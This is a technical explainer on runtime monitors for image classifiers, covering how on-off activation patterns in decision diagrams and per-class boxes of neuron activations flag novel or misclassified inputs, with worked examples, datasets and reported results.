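# Runtime Monitors Built from Neural Network Activation Patterns and Abstractions

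## What an activation monitor records and what its warning means

An activation monitor runs beside a trained neural network and either accepts the network's prediction or raises a warning. To build one, engineers pass the training data through the trained network again, record how the neurons of an inner layer respond, and store that record as a simple set. A warning means that a new input has produced a response outside the set. Most research on these monitors concerns classifiers, which sort inputs (usually images) into a fixed list of classes.

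The idea came from formal verification, which proves properties of programs for all possible inputs, and was first applied to automated driving. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons were on and off for each class, and also tried the method on a network that identifies the car ahead for highway piloting. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) replaced the on-off record with a range of values per neuron, a kind of set already common in program analysis. According to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), a second group independently arrived at the range idea at about the same time because it needed such a record to prove safety properties of perception networks.

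### A classifier has to pick something

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list, with each neuron producing one of the returned numbers. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), keeps positive numbers and turns the rest into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its value is above zero. The activation vector is the list of values that one layer's neurons take for one input, and the watched layer is the layer whose activation vectors a monitor reads.

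The last layer outputs one number per class, and the classifier returns the class with the largest number. To make these outputs look like probabilities, designers usually add the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides by the sum of the results. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these values is the softmax score. Tripling the outputs to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the softmax score to 0.95.

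A classifier always gives one class the highest score, so a classifier for cars, trucks and pedestrians returns one of those three even for a scooter, a cow or a frame of static. Softmax cannot add a "none of these" option, since its values for the three classes must add up to one whatever the input. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this in their 2018 paper with a scooter that the network classifies as a car.

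A low softmax score sometimes reveals an input unlike the training data, but networks can also give such inputs high scores. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits and got an average score of 91%. The 2023 tutorial ran a similar test with 10,000 pictures of clothing, and a digit classifier gave roughly 4,000 of them a score between 0.95 and 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that foreign or misclassified inputs still tend to score lower than correctly classified ones. The softmax score is therefore a poor measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs, and it remains the usual baseline for comparing detectors.

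The correct answer is not available at runtime, so a perception system cannot check its output directly. Engineers can instead compare the output with a second sensor, the laws of physics or the previous video frame. These checks work for any algorithm, but inspecting inner layers requires a neural network.

### Building the record and checking against it

Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues use the same loop, and most later work keeps to it.

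1. Train the network in the usual way and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Pass the training data through it again, and drop every input that the network gets wrong.
3. File the activation vector of each remaining input, taken at the watched layer, under the input's class.
4. For each class, form an abstraction: a simple set that contains every vector on file and usually more.

The resulting set is the accepted region of the class. It may consist of on-off patterns (one bit per neuron), which a compact graph called a binary decision diagram can store, or of boxes, which give a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If the monitor only stored a list of the recorded vectors, it would warn almost all the time, because hardly any new input reproduces a recorded vector exactly. A set that is too large never warns. Henzinger and colleagues did not think that dropping the misclassified inputs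 in step 2 was crucial for detecting new classes, though doing so seemed to reduce the number of misses in their experiments.

When the network classifies an input in operation, say as a car, the monitor takes the activation vector from the same pass and checks whether it lies inside the accepted region for cars. If it does, the system accepts the prediction. If not, the system reports "do not know" or hands the case to another component. Checking only the predicted class's region is stricter than checking the regions of all classes, because a strange object classified as a car still causes a warning if its vector lies outside the region for cars but inside the region for trucks.

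Take an invented layer of two neurons and three correctly classified training pictures of cars, with activation vectors (1.2, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.5, 0). The on-off patterns on file are 10 and 11. The box runs from 0.9 to 1.5 for the first neuron and from 0 to 0.1 for the second. Suppose the network labels four new inputs as cars:

| Activation vector | On-off patterns | Box |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.1) | accept | accept |
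| (3.0, 0) | accept | warn |
| (1.0, 0.8) | accept | warn |
| (0, 2.0) | warn | warn |

No training picture produced any of these four vectors, yet each abstraction accepts some of them. If a picture of a scooter produced the first vector, neither monitor would give a warning.

### The guarantee runs one way

Let S be the set of vectors recorded for a class and R the region the monitor accepts for that class. R is built to contain all of S, so a new vector v outside R is guaranteed only to be one that no recorded training input of that class produced. Henzinger and colleagues state this guarantee in an equivalent form, that the monitor accepts every input used to build it.

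The argument needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, whereas a statistical detector might, for instance, fit a bell curve to each neuron's values and reject the tails. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a warning about an unseen pattern is "always genuine". They expected this to make certification easier, since road data will probably differ from any test set and so undermine probabilistic claims. But "genuine" here means only that the activations are new, and the prediction may still be correct.

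With exact on-off patterns and no tolerance, their monitor for handwritten digits warned on 7.66% of the validation images, all of which were ordinary digits from known classes. The network had misclassified 10.70% of the images that drew a warning, compared with 1.19% of the whole set. Images that drew a warning were thus about nine times as likely to be misclassified as images overall, but if the monitor's job is to find errors, roughly nine warnings in ten were false alarms. These rates also imply that about 0.37% of all images, close to a third of the network's mistakes, were misclassified without a warning.

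The absence of a warning does not prove that the network's output is correct. The abstraction contains activation vectors that no training input produced, and the monitor accepts those too. Even a monitor that stored only the exact training vectors could miss an error, because layers discard information and two quite different inputs can have the same activation vector at the watched layer. Everything after that layer then computes the same result for both, so a scooter that has the same vector as a car in the training set is classified as a car without a warning.

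Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for converged abstractions, which are those that no further input of a known class would enlarge. With a converged abstraction, the monitor accepts every correct prediction, and a warning shows that the input does not belong to the predicted class. However, no finite collection of data can establish convergence. In their experiments, they simulated convergence by adding the test images of known classes to the record, which necessarily removed the false alarms on those images. In practice, the condition is more useful for diagnosing false alarms, which mean that the record is still too small or the set around it is too tight.

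Frequent warnings are useful even when most predictions are right. Cheng and colleagues proposed treating them as a sign that road conditions have drifted from the training data and that the network may need an update.

### The assumption about late layers

The guarantee follows from set inclusion alone, so it would hold even for a network with random weights. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that layers near the output carry high-level information, and that their activation vectors are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Whether the warnings are useful depends on this assumption.

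Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, explain why a layer's depth should matter. Early layers largely preserve distances between raw inputs, and a white car on snow may be closer in pixel values to a polar bear than to a black car. In deeper layers, distances increasingly reflect the function the network has learned, so inputs it treats alike move closer together. When the researchers projected the next-to-last layer of a network trained on ten classes of photograph onto a plane, the images formed compact groups by class. Such projections are suggestive at best, and this one included only classes the network was trained on.

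Tests comparing layers have given mixed results. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared layers one at a time in a zero-shot setting, in which a pretrained model sorts images into classes without special training on them. Most architectures detected foreign inputs best near the final layer, and single intermediate layers gave small, inconsistent gains. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) argues that intermediate layers are as informative as the next-to-last layer, but its evidence comes from combining several layers. The two results are compatible because a late layer can be the best single choice even if adding other layers improves detection.

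The second half of the assumption has a deeper problem. Training pushes apart the classes in the training data, but it doesn't push an absent class away from them, so the vectors of scooters may lie close to those of cars. The monitor is likely to be weakest on unknown objects that share the features the network uses to recognise a known class. For a new object whose vector lands inside an accepted region, Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a different kind of detector in parallel.

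### Test data

The experiments draw on a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, shoes and bags, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs, finer classes | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
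| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs of many kinds of object | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 50,000 (validation set) |

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement for MNIST, on which networks already exceeded 99.7% accuracy, and kept the same format of 28 by 28 pixels. ImageNet, the dataset behind the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), is far larger and more varied. The founding monitor papers used only the small datasets. Their MNIST monitor watched a layer of 40 neurons, so its success is weak evidence that such monitors would work on large networks.

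Researchers can test a monitor on unknown classes by leaving some classes out of training. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on the first k classes of a dataset, built the monitor from the same training images, and then ran both on test images of all the classes. Every image from a withheld class is a novel input, which the network cannot label correctly. A misclassified input is an image from a known class that the network labels incorrectly.

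The other common test keeps the training set whole and uses images from a different source, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Some are much harder to detect than others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, counts CIFAR-100 as near and MNIST digits as far. The benchmark also excludes more than a thousand photographs from each of two other collections because their content overlaps with the known classes. Far inputs differ from the training data in style as well as subject, so a detector can do well on them by picking up on style alone. It can't do this with withheld classes, because they come from the same source as the known ones.

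### Two measures

A plain monitor outputs yes or no, and its performance is measured by the share of unwanted inputs it catches and the share of good inputs it wrongly stops. Many detectors instead return a score and leave the threshold open. Papers summarise the performance of such detectors with AUROC and FPR95.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose a detector gives four normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5, and four OOD inputs the scores 3, 6, 7 and 8. The OOD input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

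FPR95 fixes the threshold so that the detector judges 95% of one group correctly, and reports the error rate on the other group. With four inputs in each group, 95% means all four. To catch every OOD input, the threshold must drop to 3, and the detector then also flags the normal inputs with scores 4 and 5, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. To accept every normal input, the threshold must sit above 5, and the detector then misses one of the four OOD inputs, which gives 25% for the same detector and data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, treated normal inputs as the group to get 95% right, and Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD inputs a year later. AUROC is the same under either convention, but readers need to know which one a paper uses to interpret its FPR95.

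## On-off activation patterns stored in decision diagrams

The monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 reduces the activation vector of a ReLU layer to an on-off pattern, in which bit i is 1 if the value of neuron i is above zero and 0 otherwise. The monitor doesn't read the other layers, so they can be of any size and use any activation function.

Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, but others are possible. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) allows each neuron its own threshold, such as its average value on the training data, and also extends the record from one bit per neuron to several.

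A single bit does not record how strongly a neuron responds. Values of 0.01 and 5 both become 1, while 0 becomes 0. A slight change in lighting can therefore flip the bits of neurons whose values are close to zero. A monitor that requires an exact match warns at every such flip, so the 2018 design allows a few bits to differ.

### The set kept for each class

For each class, the recorded patterns form a set Z(0). Z(1) adds to it every pattern that differs from a member of Z(0) in exactly one bit, Z(2) extends Z(1) in the same way, and so on. Z(γ) therefore contains exactly the patterns within Hamming distance γ of some recorded pattern. Cheng and colleagues call this set the γ-comfort zone of the class. Their monitor consists of one such set per class, all with the same γ.

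These sets grow quickly but remain small compared with the number of possible patterns. A pattern of 40 bits has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so with γ = 2 each recorded pattern adds up to 820 others. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, which limits Z(2) for one digit to about five million of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible patterns. The MNIST monitor with γ = 2 still accepted 99.4% of the validation images, so the patterns that real digits produce must be concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

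### How a decision diagram works

At runtime the monitor only has to check whether the new pattern is in the set stored for the predicted class. A binary decision diagram (BDD) lets it do this without going through the patterns one by one. A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one bit and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. A lookup starts at the top node, follows the edge that matches each tested bit, and ends at either "accept" or "reject". All paths test the bits in the same order. Merging nodes with identical continuations keeps the graph small, as does removing any node whose two edges lead to the same place, since its bit makes no difference.

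The 2018 paper illustrates the enlargement with a layer of three neurons and a single recorded pattern, 001. The diagram for {001} has three nodes. It tests the bits in order, rejecting a pattern if bit 1 or bit 2 is 1 and otherwise accepting it if bit 3 is 1. No path tests a bit twice, so a lookup takes at most three steps here and at most d steps for a layer of d neurons. This limit does not depend on the number of patterns in the set, so enlarging the set does not raise it.

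The enlargement uses existential quantification. Quantifying a set over bit j gives every pattern that would be in the set for at least one value of bit j, so bit j no longer affects membership. In the table, a dash marks a bit that can be 0 or 1.

| Quantified bit | Result | Patterns it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –01 | 001, 101 |
| 2 | 0–1 | 001, 011 |
| 3 | 00– | 000, 001 |

The union of the three results is {000, 001, 011, 101}, which contains the recorded pattern and every pattern one bit away from it. This works for any set, because quantifying over bit j adds exactly those patterns that differ from a member only in bit j. A second round adds 010, 100 and 111, leaving out only 110, which differs from 001 in all three bits.

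The enlarged set has four patterns instead of one, but its diagram grows only from three nodes to four. If the first two bits are both 0, the diagram accepts without testing bit 3. If both are 1, it rejects. If they differ, it goes to a shared node that accepts only if bit 3 is 1. Cheng gives a similar example with the four-bit patterns that begin with 1 and end with 0. The diagram tests the first and last bits instead of listing all four patterns.

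The full construction first adds every recorded pattern to the diagram of its class. It then enlarges each class's set γ times. Each time, it quantifies the set over each of the d bits separately and takes the union of the d results.

With 40 neurons, ten classes and γ = 2, this takes 800 quantifications, all of them before the network goes into operation.

### Results on handwritten digits

The MNIST network in the 2018 experiment had two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, followed by fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons and an output layer of ten. Cheng and colleagues monitored the 40-neuron layer. The first three columns of the table give their settings and results, and the last two are calculated from those.

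| γ | Images that drew a warning | Share of these that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

At γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified, so 0.82% of all images were both flagged and misclassified. The network's overall error rate was 1.19%, so the monitor caught 69% of its errors. These percentages fit a set of 10,000 images with 119 errors, of which the monitor caught 82, 44 and 19 at γ = 0, 1 and 2. False alarms on correctly classified digits fell from 684 to 157 and then to 41.

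Cheng and colleagues stressed that the monitor with γ = 2 gives no warning on 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its warnings point to a real error. However, it misses 100 of the 119 errors. Discarding every image with a warning would reduce the error rate only from 1.19% to 1.01%, compared with 0.40% for γ = 0. The tolerance makes each warning more credible but loses most of the detections, so the best γ depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed error.

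These figures measure how well the monitor finds misclassified inputs. The 2018 paper gives no such figures for novel inputs, and no warning rates for its highway-piloting network, which uses lane markings and detected vehicles to select the car in front.

### Results on traffic signs

The second experiment used a GTSRB network with a last hidden layer of 84 neurons. The researchers built a monitor for the stop sign only. It tracked the quarter of these neurons to which the network's stop-sign output was most sensitive.

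| γ | Images that drew a warning | Share of these that were misclassified | Counts that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 errors in 79 warnings |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 in 36 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 in 17 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 in 11 |

The MNIST calculation does not work for this table, because using the network's 3.27% error rate over all signs would mean that the monitor caught 102% of the errors at γ = 0. The warning rates must therefore cover a smaller group of images than the error rate. They fit a group of 240, presumably the images that the network labelled as stop signs, and the counts in the last column depend on that inference.

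If the counts are right, raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 68 of 79 warnings while losing only two of the eight errors detected at γ = 0. This is a much better tradeoff than on MNIST, but it is based on a handful of images of one sign. The most quoted figure, that over half of the warnings were right, would mean six of eleven images. The share of errors caught is unknown because the paper does not give the total number of errors in this smaller group.

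### Memory and time

Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of BDDs at around 200 variables, or about 200 neurons at one bit each. For wider layers, they suggested monitoring only some of the neurons.

In practice the limit can be much lower. Henzinger and colleagues tried the on-off monitor on the same two network designs, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The monitor worked for the layer of 40 neurons, but its construction ran out of memory for the full layer of 84.

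The size of a diagram depends on the order in which it tests the bits. Suppose the 40 neurons of a layer form 20 pairs, and the set contains every pattern in which the two neurons of each pair agree. A diagram that tests the two bits of each pair one after the other needs 60 nodes. If it tests one neuron from every pair first and then all their partners, it needs more than three million, because each of the 2^20 combinations of the first 20 bits must lead to a different node. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Engineers therefore rely on heuristics to reorder the bits.

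Enlargement can also make the diagram grow. Without it, a diagram needs at most one node per bit of each recorded pattern. With γ = 2, the diagram must distinguish strings by how many mismatches they have so far with each recorded pattern, because one more mismatch may rule out one string but not another. Different combinations of mismatch counts can require different nodes, and a large training set allows many combinations.

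Henzinger and colleagues also compared running times on MNIST. The on-off monitor, watching one layer, took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 test images. Their own box monitor, watching four layers, took 8 and 2 seconds. But the 8 seconds exclude clustering the training vectors beforehand, which took about 159 seconds on average, so the boxes were faster only at runtime. They attribute the time needed to check a pattern to the difficulty of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. But a lookup in a finished BDD only follows one path and doesn't require solving that problem, so the 17 seconds may reflect their implementation more than the method.

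*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, presents on-off patterns as a way to reduce memory use. The patterns themselves do take little memory. At 84 bits each, those of all 39,209 GTSRB training images would take up about 0.4 MB as a plain list. The decision diagram causes the memory problem, above all when it stores the neighbourhood of every pattern in advance.

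### Searching a plain list of patterns

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) store activation patterns in a list instead of a decision diagram in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. For each new input, their detector finds the smallest Hamming distance to any stored pattern of the predicted class, a restriction they specify in their conference slides. It computes each distance by using an XOR to mark the positions where two bit strings differ, then counting the marks. Graphics processors can do this for many thousands of patterns in parallel.

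If the smallest distance to a recorded pattern exceeds a threshold τ, the input counts as out-of-distribution for that layer. For a single layer, this gives the same answer as a lookup in Z(τ), because both check whether any recorded pattern lies within τ bits. A correctly classified training image still never causes a warning, because its distance from its own stored pattern is zero. The diagram stores every acceptable pattern in advance, whereas the list requires computing distances at runtime.

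Storing patterns without a decision diagram also made it possible to monitor wide convolutional layers. Each filter in such a layer produces a grid of values called a channel, so a layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 values would need patterns of 401,408 bits. Olber and colleagues first reduce each channel to its maximum or average. The maximum worked better in their tests. They then set the smallest p percent of the 512 numbers to 0 and the remaining positive ones to 1.

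Under the percentile threshold, a 1 means that a channel is among the strongest for this image, whereas in the 2018 monitor it means that a neuron is active. With p = 90, only about 51 of the 512 bits can be 1. A threshold of zero would probably be much less informative after taking the maximum, since one positive value among a channel's 784 would set its bit to 1.

The researchers gave two theoretical reasons for the method. First, earlier work had shown that ReLU networks use far fewer activation patterns than are possible, which agrees with the MNIST figures above. Second, the researchers proved that a training image does not update the incoming weights of neurons it leaves inactive, so its pattern marks the part of the network it helped to shape. Neither reason implies that a foreign image will produce an unfamiliar pattern.

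No layer worked best everywhere, and the best percentile depended on the kind of OOD input. *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) gives an example from a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST. At one layer, p = 30 separated clothing from MNIST digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With p = 90 the figures were 64% and 79%. The detector therefore searches for the best settings at each layer and combines the layers that do best, either by adding up their distances relative to their thresholds or by voting. Unlike the 2018 monitor, it needs a set of OOD images reserved for this tuning.

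### Results without diagrams

A detector tuned on foreign images may learn to recognise only the dataset they came from, which makes it easy to overstate its performance. In each run, Olber and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on one dataset, tuned the detector with a foreign dataset, and tested it with a different foreign dataset. They averaged the results over 308 runs, using seven image collections and two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

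On VGG-16 the average AUROC was 91.4%. The runner-up, the Mahalanobis method, reached 88.4%. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's activation vectors and measures the distance to the nearest class. On ResNet-50 the result was only slightly ahead, at 85.7% against 85.6% for ODIN, which adjusts the softmax score. Accuracy, which also depends on the chosen threshold, was about one percentage point higher than the runner-up's on both networks.

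The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern detector reached an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 91.5% for ODIN. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the pattern detector reached 92.9%, compared with 84.3% for the Mahalanobis method.

The lead in accuracy also depends on how the researchers chose their configuration. They tried sixteen combinations of layer count, voting rule and tuning criterion on each network, then compared those that did best on the 308 runs with competing methods that used the settings from their original papers. On VGG-16, only two of the sixteen combinations were more accurate than the Mahalanobis method. The experiments support the claim that binary patterns can compete with detectors that use the full activation values, but they don't clearly show that binary patterns are better.

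The speed results are less open to dispute. On a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, the method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, compared with 2 and 7 for the softmax baseline and 217 and 86 for the Mahalanobis method. Memory use grows in proportion to the training data, but each image takes only 512 bits per monitored layer, so the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet-1K would take up about 77 MB per layer.

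### What has followed

In July 2023 the group applied the stored patterns to object detectors, networks that locate and label several objects in one picture. Their method (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*) stores one pattern for each training detection that has the right label and overlaps sufficiently with the real object. At runtime, it measures the distance from each detected object's pattern to the nearest stored pattern of its predicted class. The researchers trained on a dataset with 20 object classes and tested on one with 80, including the original 20.

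With Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the AUROC rose from 71.0% for the features entering the detection head, the part that labels the objects, to 73.0% at the head's first hidden layer and 77.1% at its second. In these ordinary layers, unlike in pooled channels, the 2018 threshold of zero worked better than percentile thresholds. At the second hidden layer, the AUROC fell from 77.1% to 75.0% with p = 90. Using the average distance to all stored patterns instead of the distance to the nearest one helped most for the features entering the head, where it raised the AUROC from 71.0% to 76.6%. But averaging gives up the guarantee, because a training object with an unusual pattern can have a large average distance.

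In more recent work, Yahiaoui and colleagues use on-off patterns to sort the training images of a class into groups, then build a box around each group. Comparing patterns by Hamming distance avoids clustering on the full activation values, which is difficult when there are many neurons. For convolutional layers, they replace each channel's bit with the fraction of positions at which the channel is positive. This distinguishes a channel that is positive at one position out of 784 from one that is positive at half of them, whereas both would count as active if only the sign of the maximum were used.

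*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) takes the patterns back to formal verification. It defines patterns over the neurons in all hidden layers, not just one, and uses them as specifications when checking a network's robustness.

BDDs have also returned in a smaller role, as a first filter. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that search past inputs for close neighbours of the current one. A BDD first checks whether any earlier input fell into the same cell of a coarse grid or an adjacent one. Usually none did, and the search ends. Otherwise an exact comparison can follow, so the BDD no longer has to represent every acceptable pattern by itself.

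## Boxes around the activations of each class

An on-off pattern cannot distinguish a weak response from a strong one, and a decision diagram can exhaust the available memory if it stores enough patterns. A box avoids both problems by storing only each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training inputs of a class. Program analysts have used boxes since the 1970s to bound the values of a program's variables. Henzinger and colleagues released their box monitor in 2019 and presented it at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

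### From vectors to boxes

The box for a class covers the range of values that each neuron takes in the activation vectors recorded for that class at a monitored layer of d neurons. For neuron i, the lower bound l_i is the smallest recorded value and the upper bound u_i is the largest. The box contains every vector v with l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i for all d neurons, so a vector is outside the box if even one neuron is out of range. Unlike on-off patterns, this definition does not assume a ReLU layer.

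The vectors of one class often fall into separate groups, as sevens with and without a crossbar might. One box around both groups would also cover the gap between them, so Henzinger and colleagues first split the vectors of each class into clusters and build one box per cluster. This step is optional, but they found that it could make the monitor much more precise.

They use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts from k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Since k-means needs the number of clusters in advance, they start with one and add more until the improvement falls below a threshold τ. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives the exact rule, which is to stop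 at k clusters if 1 − E(k+1)/E(k) < τ, where E(k) is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and their centres when there are k clusters. A larger τ stops the search earlier and leaves fewer, larger boxes.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with five vectors: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second, so its area is 0.72. If the first three vectors form one cluster and the last two another, the two boxes have areas of 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to an eighth of the original area.

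For these vectors, E falls 80% when a second cluster is added, from 1.07 to 0.22. A third cluster would lower it to 0.11, an improvement of just under 50%, so a threshold of τ = 0.5 stops the search at two clusters. With τ = 0.07, which Henzinger and colleagues used on MNIST, the search would continue until each of the five vectors had its own box, which would accept only that exact vector. A low threshold therefore makes sense only when a class has many training inputs.

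### An example with two neurons

Henzinger and colleagues explain the monitor with a small network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and a watched layer of two ReLU neurons. The neurons compute v1 = ReLU(−0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2) and v2 = ReLU(0.3·x1 + 0.6·x2). The two classes, here called A and B, each get a single box.

| Class | Recorded vectors (v1, v2) | Range of v1 | Range of v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
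| B | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |

Suppose the output layer gives class A the score v2 and class B the score 1.6·v1. This layer classifies all nine training inputs correctly. The network then receives four new inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | True class | Vector (v1, v2) | Prediction | Box that contains the vector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
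| (0.75, 0.15) | A | (0, 0.315) | A | A | accept |
| (0.95, 0.25) | A | (0.010, 0.435) | A | none | warn |
| (0.60, 0.53) | unknown | (0.304, 0.498) | A | B | warn |
| (0.40, 0.58) | unknown | (0.384, 0.468) | B | B | accept |

The second input triggers a false alarm because its v2 is higher than that of any training input of class A. The third input is novel, and its vector lies inside the box for B. But the network predicts A, with a score of 0.498 against 0.486 for B, so the monitor checks only the box for A. It warns because the input's v1 exceeds that box's upper limit of 0.04.

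A vector can lie in the box for B even though the network predicts A, because the box includes regions with no training vectors. The third vector lies in such a region, in the upper left corner of the box, where the network predicts A. The fourth input is also novel, but the network predicts B and the vector lies well inside the box for B, so the monitor misses it.

Henzinger and colleagues show the same effect on real data by plotting two neurons from an MNIST network trained on two digits. Most images of a third digit fall outside every box. Some fall inside a box for one known digit, but the monitor still rejects them if the network predicts the other.

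### Storage and updating

A box for d neurons takes 2d numbers to store, however many vectors it encloses. A box takes 168 numbers for the 84-neuron layer on which the on-off monitor ran out of memory. Building a box from m vectors takes one pass through their m × d values. A lookup needs at most 2d comparisons per box and can stop checking a box at the first violated bound. If a class has several boxes, storage and lookup time grow in proportion to their number.

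Adding a new vector to a box also takes 2d comparisons, one for each bound, and the monitor moves only the bounds that the vector exceeds. The update doesn't require the old vectors, so engineers can process a large dataset piece by piece. Clustering complicates this, because ordinary k-means works on all the vectors of a class at once. Henzinger and colleagues suggest replacing it with a version that processes vectors as they arrive.

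Boxes are efficient because they treat each neuron separately. They do not record which values occurred together, so they also accept combinations that never occurred. Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons, but neither outperformed boxes in their tests.

### Two propositions

In their first proposition, Henzinger and colleagues show that the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build the monitor. The network is deterministic, so the same input produces the same prediction and activation vector again. That vector belongs to one cluster of the predicted class, and that cluster's box contains it by construction. Splitting a class into more clusters does not affect the argument.

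The proposition has two limits. It covers only inputs whose vectors were used to build a box, and the construction drops misclassified training inputs, so the monitor may warn about some of them. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Each bound of a box is a value from some training vector, which therefore lies exactly on the border and may fall just outside if the deployed network rounds differently from the one that produced the record. Wu and colleagues list precise computation among the conditions for a reliable monitor. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues move every bound outwards by a small constant, which also allows for such differences.

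The second proposition concerns a converged abstraction, one that no further input of a known class would enlarge. If an input x belongs to class y and the network predicts y, the activation vector of x must already lie inside the region for y, because otherwise adding it would enlarge the region. The monitor therefore accepts x. If a converged monitor raises a warning, the prediction must be wrong, and x is either a novel input or a misclassified input of a known class.

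Convergence does not limit the number of misses. A box with infinite bounds has converged, because nothing can enlarge it, but it never gives a warning. The proposition is useful only if the region converges while it is still small.

### Why data cannot confirm convergence

Convergence must hold for every possible input of the known classes, so a single warning on a correct prediction disproves it. No finite number of accepted inputs can prove it, because the next input may still fall outside the boxes.

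Suppose engineers test a monitor on 10,000 new, correctly classified inputs from known classes, and it accepts every one. A monitor that wrongly rejected 0.03% of such inputs would still accept all 10,000 about 5% of the time, because 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05. The test therefore cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 0.03% with more than 95% confidence. For a network that processes ten images per second, that rate means one false alarm every five to six minutes. The 0.03% limit holds only if the inputs in operation come from the same source as the test inputs.

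A counting argument bounds the probability that a single box raises a false alarm. If one of m + 1 vectors of a class is set aside at random and the box is built from the other m, the vector set aside falls outside the box only if it alone has the largest or smallest value for some neuron. With d neurons, this can be true of at most 2d of the m + 1 vectors, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2d/(m + 1).

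For MNIST, with about 6,000 images per digit and a layer of 40 neurons, this limit is 1.3%. For GTSRB, with an average of 912 images per sign and a layer of 84 neurons, it is 18%. The actual rate can be much lower, because many ReLU neurons have a smallest value of zero. It can also be higher, because the argument treats training images and new images as interchangeable, although the network has learned only from the training images. Splitting a class into several boxes raises the limit, since each box has its own borders.

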